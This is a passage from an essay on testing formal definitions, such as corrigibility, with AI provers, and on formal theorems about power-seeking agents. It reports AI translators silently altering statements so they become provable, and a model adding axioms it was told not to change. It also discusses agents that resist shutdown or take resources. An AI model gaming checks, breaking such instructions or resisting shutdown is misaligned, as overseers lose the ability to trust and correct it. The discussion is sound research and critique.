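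Proving expected lemmas could cover some of these gaps. For instance, one could prove that each of the 26 sporadic groups has the right number of elements. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of discussions among Lean users, one contributor thought that these groups should be easy to define but that proving anything about the definitions would be much harder. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019), an earlier Lean statement of the classification, omits proofs by using an axiom from which any statement follows, so no lemma proved with that axiom could have tested a definition. Testing definitions with lemmas is much more practical when proofs take little effort.

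The case is different when nobody knows whether the theorem is true. Suppose half of all AI-written statements are faithful, and a prover succeeds on 80% of the true and faithful ones.

When everyone already believes a theorem, most errors in stating it make the statement false. Suppose 10% of the unfaithful statements are easy to prove and the rest are false. For a theorem about a new concept, suppose there is only a 25% chance that it holds under a faithful definition, and that half of the unfaithful definitions make it easy to prove.

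| | Believed theorem | New concept |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a proof if the statement is faithful | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a proof if it is unfaithful | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that it is faithful before the proof | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that it is faithful after the proof | 89% | 29% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a proof can be evidence against a definition. Doubt about the theorem alone isn't enough to cause this. If 10% of the unfaithful statements were easy in both cases, the proof would still raise the chance for the new concept to 67%. The proof counts against the definition only when unfaithful definitions are more likely than faithful ones to yield the theorem, as the selection argument implies they are for concepts such as corrigibility.

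The Hodge conjecture lies between these cases. It is roughly the claim that certain topological features of a shape defined by polynomial equations are combinations, with fractions as coefficients, of smaller algebraic shapes inside it. The formal statement is so long because Mathlib still lacks several of the concepts, including the map that assigns a topological feature to each smaller shape. Because the conjecture is open, a surprisingly short proof of the formal version would be a reason to suspect the definitions.

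But mathematicians do know some things about the Hodge conjecture. Solomon Lefschetz proved an important special case in the 1920s, and in the early 1960s Michael Atiyah and Friedrich Hirzebruch showed that the conjecture is false if the coefficients must be whole numbers. If the definitions are right, a strong prover should eventually be able to use them to prove Lefschetz's result and refute the whole-number version. Agent foundations has fewer such results, but the failures of utility indifference could be used the same way. Any acceptable definition of corrigibility should allow a proof that the agent with the arm isn't corrigible.

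### Can AI systems check fidelity?

Few people have time to read 5,600 lines of definitions, but an AI system could read them instead. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. Each of the 460 items in its benchmark, FaithAlign, contains an informal statement, its Lean translation, the surrounding text and the Lean definitions involved. Four experts spent about eight person-months linking each phrase to the matching code and marking whether the two agree. They found at least one defect in 296 of the 460 translations.

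One came from an earlier benchmark that experts had curated. The textbook's theorem applied to vector spaces over either the real or the complex numbers, as an earlier page explained, but the Lean version covered only complex vector spaces.

The best of the eight models, GPT-6 Astra, correctly judged whether a translation was faithful 93.1% of the time, averaged over the faithful and unfaithful items. It was much worse at identifying defects, finding all of them in only 34.3% of the unfaithful items and only 4.5% of those with two or more. When an item had exactly two, it found just one of them 68% of the time. So a model's verdict may be good enough for rejecting bad translations, but a translation that somebody has repaired using the model's comments probably still has errors.

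A second test gave the models 146 items without the surrounding text. For 85 of these, the correct answer was therefore that it was impossible to tell. GPT-6 Astra gave that answer only 28.2% of the time, and otherwise seems to have filled in its own assumption. When given the missing text, it judged both a faithful and an unfaithful reading correctly for 96.9% of those 85 items. This is worrying for corrigibility, because no textbook settles what the word means, so a confident verdict would depend on whatever meaning the model supplied.

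Relying on AI judges has already caused problems in one large project. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, using mainly AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Hansen and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but one of those users, Jack McCarthy, couldn't find any without a fatal error.

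### Checks that use a prover

Other checks rely on proofs instead of a model's opinion. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems and used a language model to make each one false. Eight AI systems then translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove and to refute every translation. If a false step turns into a provable statement, the translator must have changed its meaning. Cornish and colleagues call this *silent correction*.

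In one example, a false step involved the equation 3ˣ = 5. The translator Kimina made x a natural number instead of a real one. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the assumption was impossible and the conclusion followed trivially. Kimina had correctly made x a real number in the unaltered version.

All four systems specially trained for translation often corrected false steps silently, and the one that translated true steps best, Goedel, did so most often. The four general-purpose models did this much less often. Cornish and colleagues think silent correction is a likely side effect of training systems to produce correct Lean proofs. This comparison is some of the most direct evidence that rewarding provability changes how a system translates, but it isn't conclusive, because the specialised systems were also far smaller than the general ones.

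Newer models can also silently correct errors when translating a proof. Hansen and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the model returned a correct proof using (x − 1)²(x + 1). They found subtler changes in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, where one written estimate uses four extra derivatives and the closest Lean version uses five. The theorem stayed the same in these cases, so the changes don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether it is true. But if a system silently corrected a definition, the theorem would be about something else.

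FaithformBench gives only a lower limit on unfaithfulness. Its designers point out that a translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score. It also tests single steps of reasoning rather than definitions, but researchers could adapt it by deleting a clause from a definition of corrigibility, asking for a translation, and checking whether the clause reappears in it.

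Mohammad and Sheikh try to detect changes of meaning more generally. Their program generates statements that should follow from the informal original, statements that shouldn't, and statements that should imply it, then checks whether the same relations hold for the Lean version. On a set of statements with deliberate errors, it caught 89.6% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful ones. A language model judge caught 63.3% at the same rate of false alarms. Flagging every statement that a prover couldn't prove caught only 41.2%, because the prover could prove the rest of the faulty statements.

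The 89.6% is probably too high, because the program looks for the same four types of error that the researchers inserted. But on 384 translations from a real AI system, it agreed with human experts nearly as well as they agreed with one another.

The method also cannot, in principle, distinguish between two true statements. If P is a theorem, any statement implies P, since one can prove P without using that statement. A perfect prover would therefore find that Fermat's Last Theorem and 2 + 2 = 4 imply each other. In practice, the check can often tell true statements apart because it gives Lean only 30 seconds per question and the prover is too weak to prove them from scratch in that time, so the check would become less useful as provers improved.

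Comparing definitions avoids this problem. Two definitions of "prime" are equivalent only if they apply to the same numbers, however strong the prover is. So the idea may work better for definitions than for the theorems it was designed for.

A mistake in the paper also shows the value of trying to refute statements. An AI system had translated the theorem that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, but used monoids, which are like groups except that their elements need not have inverses. The program accepted the translation, and Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as one of convention, but the new statement is false. The whole numbers 0, 1, 2, ... form a monoid under addition, and the set {0, 1} forms a monoid in which combining two elements gives the larger one. The map that sends 0 to 0 and every positive whole number to 1 is a homomorphism between them. Its kernel is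 trivial because only 0 goes to 0, but it is not injective because 1 and 2 both go to 1.

### A limit on faithful translation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, if it must always either give a faithful translation or correctly report that none exists. They imagine a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials. For one of them, p, the author defines n as the smallest natural number for which

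p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if some n gives an equation with no solution. If no such n exists, a faithful translator must, on this view, refuse to translate the remark. It therefore has to decide whether such an n exists before it can translate.

The translator must decide whether some value of n makes the polynomial equation unsolvable in natural numbers. This is harder than deciding whether a given polynomial equation has a solution, which no program can do in general and which is about as hard as the halting problem. Even a program that could look up the answer to every halting question would get some cases wrong or never finish on them. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of n can make the translator's task harder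 by any finite number of such levels.

This is a worst-case result about a family of texts constructed to be difficult, so we can't infer from it how often translation goes wrong in ordinary mathematics. People face the same kind of obstacle and still translate textbooks. As Hansen and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know", and they say they are working on systems that would never give an unfaithful translation. A translator could also render the remark as "if n is the smallest such number, then …". It then wouldn't have to decide whether n exists, and the reader would see the assumption.

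The theorem also has little to do with what makes corrigibility difficult. Whether n exists in the textbook's example is a definite fact, though it may be impossible to find out. Corrigibility is difficult because people haven't settled what they mean by it, and no amount of computing power would settle that.

### Procedures that limit selection

Passing a test means less if somebody tried definitions until one passed. Researchers can reduce this problem through the way they organise the work.

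Researchers can write down what they want from the definition, the clear cases and the expected lemmas before anyone looks for a proof, and then choose the definition. They shouldn't have to keep a definition that turns out to be bad, since failed proofs often show how to improve one, as Seidel found with uniform convergence. But a revised definition should count as a new version, and it needs testing on some cases that nobody used while revising it.

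It also helps if one person or system writes the definitions and another searches for the proofs. TauCeti is a partial example. People control the roadmaps that direct the work, and the roadmaps and review rules are in separate repositories, but AI systems write and review the Lean code, including both the definitions and the proofs. Even a complete separation would achieve little if the system that wrote the definitions were rewarded when they led to proofs.

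Once the definitions have passed their tests, software should lock them and the theorem statement against changes, which comparator can do. An instruction isn't enough, since GPT-5 added axioms to translations it was told not to change. The prover should also have an approved way to report that a statement looks wrong, because otherwise it can only fail or cheat.

Finally, researchers can report every variant of the definition they tried, with the computing budget for each and whether the prover proved the theorem, refuted it or reached no result. A theorem that holds under one definition out of twenty deserves less confidence than one that holds under eighteen, and a reader who sees only the successful definition can't tell the difference. A search program can record every attempt automatically, but researchers could still run several searches and publish only the log of the best one. If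 they had to register each search publicly before starting it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, other people could notice when a log was missing.

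## Can cheap proofs map how conclusions change from one definition to another?

A complete log of the definitions that a search tried is already most of a map. Researchers can finish the map by choosing the definitions and the conclusions in advance and testing every pair:

1. List the definitional variants.
2. List the conclusions that people hope, or fear, will follow from them.
3. For each pair, try to prove that the conclusion follows from the definition, and also try to refute this, usually by finding a counterexample.
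4. Put every result in a table, including the pairs for which both attempts failed.

The table then shows which conclusions hold under every definition, which hold under none, and which depend on a particular clause.

### How to read the table

Suppose four definitions of corrigibility share a core clause, that the agent stops when it sees that somebody has pressed its shutdown button. Clause M adds that the agent never acts to change the chance that it will see a press. Clause S adds that it builds only machines that also stop after a press. Here is a table with invented entries:

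| Conclusion | Core | Core + M | Core + S | Core + M + S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops when it sees a press | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| The agent leaves its shutdown cable connected | Refuted | Proved | Refuted | Proved |
| Nothing the agent has built keeps running after a press | Refuted | Refuted | Proved | Proved |
| The agent answers its operators' questions | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
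| At least one useful agent satisfies the definition | Proved | Proved | Proved | Open |

The first conclusion holds under every definition, but only because it restates the core clause. The conclusion about the cable depends on clause M, and the one about the machines depends on clause S. No combination of these clauses makes the agent answer questions, so an operator who wants answers needs another clause.

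"Open" means that the search neither proved nor refuted the conclusion within its budget. The conclusion may have a proof or a counterexample that is hard to find, or it may be impossible to settle from the usual axioms of mathematics. A larger budget or a better prover could change the entry.

The one open entry here is whether any useful agent satisfies all three clauses. An idle machine does, but if no useful agent does, the results in the last column apply only to useless machines.

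A search needs only eight results to fill the 19 settled entries, because adding a clause to a definition doesn't invalidate a proof about every agent that satisfies it, and removing a clause doesn't invalidate a counterexample. The idle machine satisfies the strictest definition and answers no questions, so this one counterexample settles the whole fourth row.

Real problems can produce all three outcomes too. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes an attempt by the AI system AlphaProof Nexus at part of Erdős problem 741, which depends on the word "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets, the share among the numbers from 1 to N never settles on one value as N grows. The share whose first digit is 1, for example, keeps moving between about 1/9 and 5/9. A mathematician can require the share to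 settle (exact density), use the highest value it keeps returning to (upper density), or use the lowest (lower density). The system disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density is still open.

### Twenty-two million implications

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a table of this kind with 22,028,942 entries. Terence Tao launched the project in September 2024, and more than 50 people worked on it.

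The project studied *magmas*, which are sets with one operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements to give an element of the same set. A *law* is an equation that must hold for all elements, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. For each of the 4,694 × 4,693 ordered pairs of distinct laws, the project asked whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. Each law therefore served both as a definition and as a possible conclusion.

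One question was whether the commutative law implies the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. Averaging shows that it doesn't. If x ◇ y is the average of x and y, the order doesn't matter, but 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) = 1 and (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 = 2. A single magma like this can settle many entries, because no law it satisfies can imply a law it violates.

Different tools and people handled different parts of the work:

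- **Automated provers** such as Vampire and Prover9, which are older than language models, found most of the proofs. With its default settings, Prover9 can derive all the consequences of a law in at most a second, except for four of the laws.
- **Other programs** looked for counterexamples, mainly by trying small multiplication tables and simple formulas like the average.
- **People** devised constructions for the implications that survived these searches. One method builds an infinite multiplication table entry by entry, using rules that ensure the first law never fails.
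- **Lean** checked the results, so contributors didn't have to trust people they had never met. Many of the informal proofs had contained significant errors.

Language models contributed little except code for displaying the results. Publicly available models were much weaker then, and the older provers worked better.

The project settled the last entry in April 2025. About two dozen of the false implications needed their own delicate constructions. The hardest took several months to refute, and its Lean proof was just over 4,000 lines long.

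The contributors formalized only 10,657 true implications and 586,925 false ones, or 2.7% of the table. The rest follow by chaining results or by reversing the order of every product in both laws. Software outside Lean derived these consequences, so Lean hasn't checked the whole table as a single theorem, though Bolan and colleagues think it could.

About 37% of the implications are true, counting each law as implying itself, but about 86% of the true ones come from 1,496 laws that hold only in a magma with a single element. One such law is x = y ◇ z. The right side doesn't mention x, so all elements must be equal. Every equation is true in a magma with one element, so each of the 1,496 laws implies all 4,694. Only about 8% of the possible implications from the other 3,198 laws are true.

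Laws that permit only one element are like definitions of corrigibility that only an idle machine satisfies. Ranking definitions by how many theorems they yield would put such cases at the top. They are easy to spot in a complete table of implications, because they imply every other entry.

### Changing one clause

The project also repeated the whole exercise for finite magmas, which made either 820 or 822 of the false implications true. A function from a finite set to itself that never sends two elements to the same place must reach every element. This need not hold in an infinite set. For example, adding 1 to each of the numbers 0, 1, 2, … never gives the same answer twice, but it also never gives 0. The map shows which implications depend on this difference.

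The count is uncertain by two because the contributors couldn't decide whether, in finite magmas,

x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) implies x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x.

The reversed version of the question was open for the same reason. Bolan and colleagues suspect that the implication is false, but the question was still open in December 2025. Prover9 had seemed to prove the implication during the project, but contributors had entered the quantifiers incorrectly, so the program had proved a different statement.

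Definitions usually have several clauses, whereas each of these laws is a single equation. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) reuses the project's tools to study the associative law combined with other laws. Some of its implications need two or more laws besides associativity as premises, which is closer to the table for corrigibility.

A map of this kind records whether a conclusion follows but may not explain why. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a machine proof from the project that was so hard to understand that Tao asked for another one, by any method. An alternative prover produced a proof with 137 steps. The report presents Krympa, a program that breaks such proofs into parts and reassembles them into shorter ones. Bolan and colleagues wonder whether they used automated provers too early and missed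 more interesting proofs. For one law, they developed a substantial theory before finding finite counterexamples that made it unnecessary, and they would never have developed it if they had found the counterexamples first.

### Arrow's theorem on a computer

Social choice theory studies rules for combining several people's preferences into one decision. Its researchers usually start from desiderata, which they call axioms, and ask whether any rule satisfies them all. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning voters' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking satisfies all of these:

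- If every voter ranks a above b, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of a and b depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose ranking the group always adopts.

There are infinitely many cases, since the number of voters and options can be as large as we like. Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, reduced them to the case of two voters and three options. Suppose a rule satisfies the axioms for a larger case. If two voters always vote the same way, it becomes a rule for one voter fewer. If everyone ranks the same option last, the group can ignore that option, and it becomes a rule for one option fewer. Tang and Lin proved that some choice of voters or option always gives a smaller rule that still satisfies all three axioms. Repeating these steps eventually gives a rule that works for two voters and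 three options, so if no such rule exists, none exists for any larger case.

The small case is still too big to check by listing every rule. Three options have 6 possible rankings, so two voters can submit 36 pairs of rankings. A rule assigns one of the 6 rankings to each pair, so there are 6³⁶, or about 10²⁸, possible rules. Tang and Lin's program built rules one pair at a time and abandoned each as soon as it broke an axiom. In less than a second, it found that only two rules satisfied the first two axioms, and each made a different voter the dictator.

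Tang and Lin then dropped the first axiom to see what changed. According to Chatterjee and Sen (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory*, only 94 rules satisfy the axiom about pairs of options by itself. That was few enough for Tang and Lin to read through them, form a conjecture about the general case and prove it. The new theorem covers Arrow's as a special case, and Chatterjee and Sen believe that nobody could have guessed it without a computer. The theorem shows that Arrow's result depends mostly on the axiom about pairs, which isn't clear from the usual proofs.

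### A catalogue of 84 impossibilities

In *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Endriss (2014) also automated the choice of axioms. They studied how someone who can rank single objects should rank sets of them, when she will receive one object from the set but doesn't know which. A voter faces this problem if an election might end in a tie.

Geist and Endriss collected 20 axioms from the literature, which can be combined in about a million ways. Tang and Lin had to prove new lemmas for each theorem, but Geist and Endriss proved one reduction that covers all 20 axioms. If a ranking satisfies the axioms for a large collection of objects, it still satisfies them after some objects are removed. An impossibility for six objects therefore holds for any larger number. The reduction works for axioms whose logical form lets them cover all objects or sets,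 but lets them require an object to exist only inside a set already mentioned in the axiom. An axiom requiring at least three objects to exist would not qualify, because removing objects could make it false.

For a fixed number of objects, each combination of axioms becomes a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, such as whether set A ranks at least as high as set B. A program called a SAT solver then determines whether all the conditions can hold together. The search covered up to eight objects, took about a day, and found 312,432 impossible combinations. Most of these just add unnecessary axioms to a smaller impossible combination, and removing those left 84 theorems.

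The catalogue shows how the result changes with the axioms. In 1984 Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg had proved that two plausible axioms conflict when there are at least six objects:

- *Dominance*: adding an object better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse.
- *Independence*: if set A is better than set B, adding the same new object to both doesn't reverse the order.

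With an extra axiom about disliking uncertainty, the conflict starts at four objects. With certain weaker forms of independence, it starts at eight.

The search also exposed a mistake in published work. In 2000, three economists claimed that four axioms exactly describe a particular way of ranking sets. Another economist found an error three years later, and Geist and Endriss later showed that no consistent ranking satisfies all four. Their proof is a few lines long. Suppose a is better than b, b is better than c, and c is better than d.

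1. Disliking uncertainty makes {b} better than {a, c}. By independence, {b, d} is at least as good as {a, c, d}.
2. A simple form of dominance makes {c, d} better than {d}. By independence, {a, c, d} is at least as good as {a, d}.
3. The fourth axiom is that replacing the better object in a pair with an even better one improves the pair, so {a, d} is better than {b, d}.

Steps 2 and 3 make {a, c, d} better than {b, d}, which contradicts step 1. Nothing therefore satisfies all the axioms, even though they had seemed reasonable enough for people to publish a theorem about them.

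People still had to decide which of the 84 theorems were worth knowing. One is merely that nobody can both like and dislike uncertainty. The catalogue also omits conflicts that first appear with nine or more objects. Geist and Endriss left out one well-known axiom, that the names of the objects shouldn't matter, because they couldn't express it in their formal language.

Reverse mathematics addresses a similar question about axioms. Logicians take a theorem and look for the weakest axioms that prove it. They often confirm the answer by deriving those axioms from the theorem, using only a weak background theory. Many ordinary theorems match one of just five systems of axioms.

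### Why these cases were favourable

A rule generated all 4,694 laws, so nobody had to argue about which to include. The laws also didn't have to match an informal idea, because the project studied them for their own sake. Geist and Endriss started with axioms that people had proposed, but software then formed every combination of them.

The questions were also unusually easy to settle. If one law implies another, a finite series of substitutions always proves it, so a long enough search will find the proof. No program can settle every question about implications between laws, but short laws cause few difficulties. With a fixed number of objects, a SAT solver can always settle whether a combination of axioms can hold together, given enough time and memory.

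These advantages are easy to lose. Nobody has a similar guarantee that true implications for finite magmas have such proofs, and the project's last open questions were about finite magmas. Chatterjee and Sen doubt that the computer method will help with social choice problems involving lotteries or goods that can be divided in any proportion, because these have infinitely many possibilities. Some finite cases are also too large. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) gives a theorem that requires at least 11 voters, which allows too many possible sets of ballots for a SAT solver to handle directly.

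Corrigibility has none of these advantages. No rule generates all its reasonable definitions, and general questions about computer programs can be as hard as the halting problem. Researchers could imitate Geist and Endriss by writing six optional clauses and having software form all 64 combinations, but they would still have to choose the clauses. Even a conclusion that held under all 64 might not be true of real agents, since every definition could share the same mistake.

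### The price of a thousand entries

The older provers settled most questions about magmas at almost no cost. Harder theorems need AI models that cost more to run, and the 2026 prices of these models vary widely.

Proofs are cheapest for problems that few people have tried. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave models 492 open conjectures about integer sequences and accepted a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30%, at an average cost of $10 per successful attempt. With a limit of $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a random sample of 100. Spending ten times as much raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points.

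Famous problems are much harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test of five models on 68 important unsolved Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none. Astra's run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Further attempts raised its total to five solutions and its cost to over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution.

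OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 look far cheaper. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 each on average. That excludes writing the papers, formalizing the proofs in Lean, and trying problems that weren't solved. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many.

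These prices give a rough cost estimate for a table of 50 definitions and 20 conclusions, which has 1,000 entries. The estimate assumes that the AI system makes one attempt at each entry, that an attempt can end in a proof or a refutation, that a failed attempt uses its whole budget, and that no entry follows from another.

| Basis for the estimate | Entries settled | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Little-studied conjectures, $50 limit | About 300 | About $38,000 |
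| Little-studied conjectures, $200 limit | About 440 | $112,000 to $200,000 |
| Important Erdős problems, $300 limit | About 30 | About $300,000 |
| OpenAI's average of $200, with no failures | 1,000 | $200,000 |

The last row is unrealistic, because some attempts will certainly fail. Which of the other rows applies depends on the statements to be proved. Simple facts that should follow from a definition are probably more like the little-studied conjectures, and the main theorems may be as hard as the Erdős problems. A table of main theorems could therefore cost $300,000 and still have 97% of its entries open.

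Related definitions would reduce the cost, because some entries would follow from others. If only a tenth of the entries needed their own attempt, every total would fall by 90%. The magma project needed direct results for less than 3% of its entries. But one attempt is often too few. Epoch AI reports that Astra solved two of the Erdős problems in only one of three attempts, so an entry could stay open through bad luck.

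Formalizing a proof can take more work than finding it. The solution to one Erdős problem was 18 pages in ordinary prose, but a Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used. A table about agents would probably need new libraries too, though its entries could share them.

The estimates also leave out the cost of having people check that the definitions are faithful. For the Erdős test, Adamczewski and Bloom used AI to translate 17 problems into Lean, and Bloom reviewed every translation. Because software can combine definitions with conclusions, people would need to check only 70 separate definitions and conclusions for a table of 1,000 entries. If each took an expert one day at $700 a day, the checking would cost $49,000, more than the proofs would cost at the cheapest rate.

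## What could a map of definitions tell us about AI agents, and what would it leave open?

Some researchers in agent foundations hope that AI proof tools will transform their field. After Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did well on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Vanessa Kosoy, who develops mathematical theories of agents, argued that good proof assistants might determine whether the field succeeds. She had in mind a safety-conscious project that kept its techniques private, and did not endorse such work at AI companies in general.

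Kosoy concedes that much of agent foundations is a search for the right formalizations, but she considers proofs an essential part of the cycle. Seidel's repair of Cauchy's theorem shows how a proof can help in such a search. Others expect that once proofs are easy to produce, the scarce skill will be posing good questions. A map of definitions could help researchers both find the right formalizations and pose good questions, because they could compare formalizations by what follows from them.

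Researchers have already made a small map of this kind by hand, without planning to. Over about ten years, they found several ways to formalize the question of whether most goals would lead a capable AI agent to seek power.

### Three claims about power

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, following earlier work by Steve Omohundro, argued that some means are useful for almost any goal. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips and an agent whose goal is to cure cancer would both benefit from staying in operation and acquiring resources. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these means, a claim known as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Later writers added power to the list. If this is right, even an AI system with a harmless-sounding goal might resist shutdown or compete with people for resources.

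Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently, if they succeeded.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A map therefore needs a separate row for each claim, or readers could mistake a proof of the first for a proof of the third.

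### Taking resources from a region

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives an early formal model. The model's universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and some actions produce new resources. Extra resources can make more actions possible but never rule any out. The agent maximizes the sum of the values it places on the final states of the regions.

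Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region and can extract resources there without lasting loss. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts some. Another theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. If the region's best and worst states differ by 5 units of utility, and the extracted resources would add 8 units elsewhere, every optimal strategy still extracts some. The theorem doesn't apply if the resources would add only 3.

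Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, and can use a unit to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in certain regions. If the region where people live is not one of them, and there are enough 0s elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits, or all but one.

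The theorems hold for any goal that meets their conditions, but they include no estimate of how many goals do. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds it unsurprising that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly. He adds that designers could make the agent care most about the human region, and it would then prefer to move resources there.

The theorems also leave open how the agent gets its resources. Any action that produces new resources counts, so an agent that traded with people could satisfy the theorems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a powerful agent to take resources by force when this yields more than trade, but whether it does depends on facts about the world that the theorems don't cover.

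### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, modelled an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each one. They defined the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s) is the total reward an optimal agent would collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward at s, which the agent can no longer influence. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. E is an average over many possible reward functions, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

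For example, suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave, such as shutdown, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to a second state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

Their main results depend on a symmetry argument. Suppose an agent can shut down, or stay on and settle in state A or state B, and only the reward of the final state matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is optimal in the other four.

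The argument works for any rewards. If shutdown is strictly best in an assignment, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A makes staying on strictly best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so those that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues say that a result holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many reassignments support it as oppose it. The imbalance can be large. With 999 other final states to choose from, shutdown has the highest reward in only one assignment in 1,000.

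Turner and colleagues state several limits to their results. The agent behaves optimally in a finite environment that it can observe completely. Every reassignment of the rewards counts equally, although designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they state in their conclusion that the results don't prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

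### Does POWER match what people mean by power?

POWER is not entirely faithful to the ordinary idea of power, as its inventors point out. A person could choose the winning numbers in a lottery, and an optimal policy does choose them, so POWER counts the person as able to win. We wouldn't ordinarily say that somebody has the power to win the lottery just because a winning ticket exists.

Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a variant that counts only what the agent knows how to do, and it can reverse the ranking of two states. Suppose one room has two exits that are easy to find, and another has one easy exit and two that the agent will almost certainly never discover. With random rewards between 0 and 1 at the exits, the second room has more POWER than the first under the original definition (3/4 against 2/3) but less under the variant (1/2 against 2/3).

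In the definition's favour, it doesn't make it true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that if power simply meant the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, it would be useful by definition. But Turner and colleagues give an example in which moving to the state with more POWER is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

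### How many states is shutdown?

The symmetry argument depends on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. In the small example, if Dreamland has three final states and only A and B lie outside it, entering Dreamland is optimal in three-fifths of the assignments.

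Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive answers. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the dreams as much the same, they give up the counting that produced the original result. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, they must also accept that designers have an easy way to keep an agent harmless.

One could object that Dreamland isn't shutdown, since the agent stays on and chooses what to dream. The objection is fair, and it shows that the theorem counts outcomes the agent can choose between. But somebody still has to decide how different two outcomes must be to count separately.

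### Turner's later doubts

Turner came to doubt how well his theorems describe real AI systems. Developers train a system with rewards, but the trained system may not be trying to maximize reward. He has said that the original paper very strongly makes the mistake of assuming that it is, and he considers the paper's focus on optimal behaviour misleading for alignment work.

A 2022 sequel that he wrote with Prasad Tadepalli drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It requires only that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect what the agent chooses. This covers many kinds of agent, including one that always picks the outcome it values least. In the example with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, such an agent also stays on in four of the six assignments, because staying on leads to two of the three final states. The result therefore doesn't depend on the agent being intelligent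 or even sensible.

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner argues that there isn't good evidence that future language models will threaten humanity without anyone directing them to a large-scale task. He worries more about people giving AI agents large projects, misuse by governments, and the concentration of power in automated systems that nobody can inspect. These doubts aren't about the proofs, and he still likes the theorems and thinks they are informative about agents that care about outcomes.

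### Random desires

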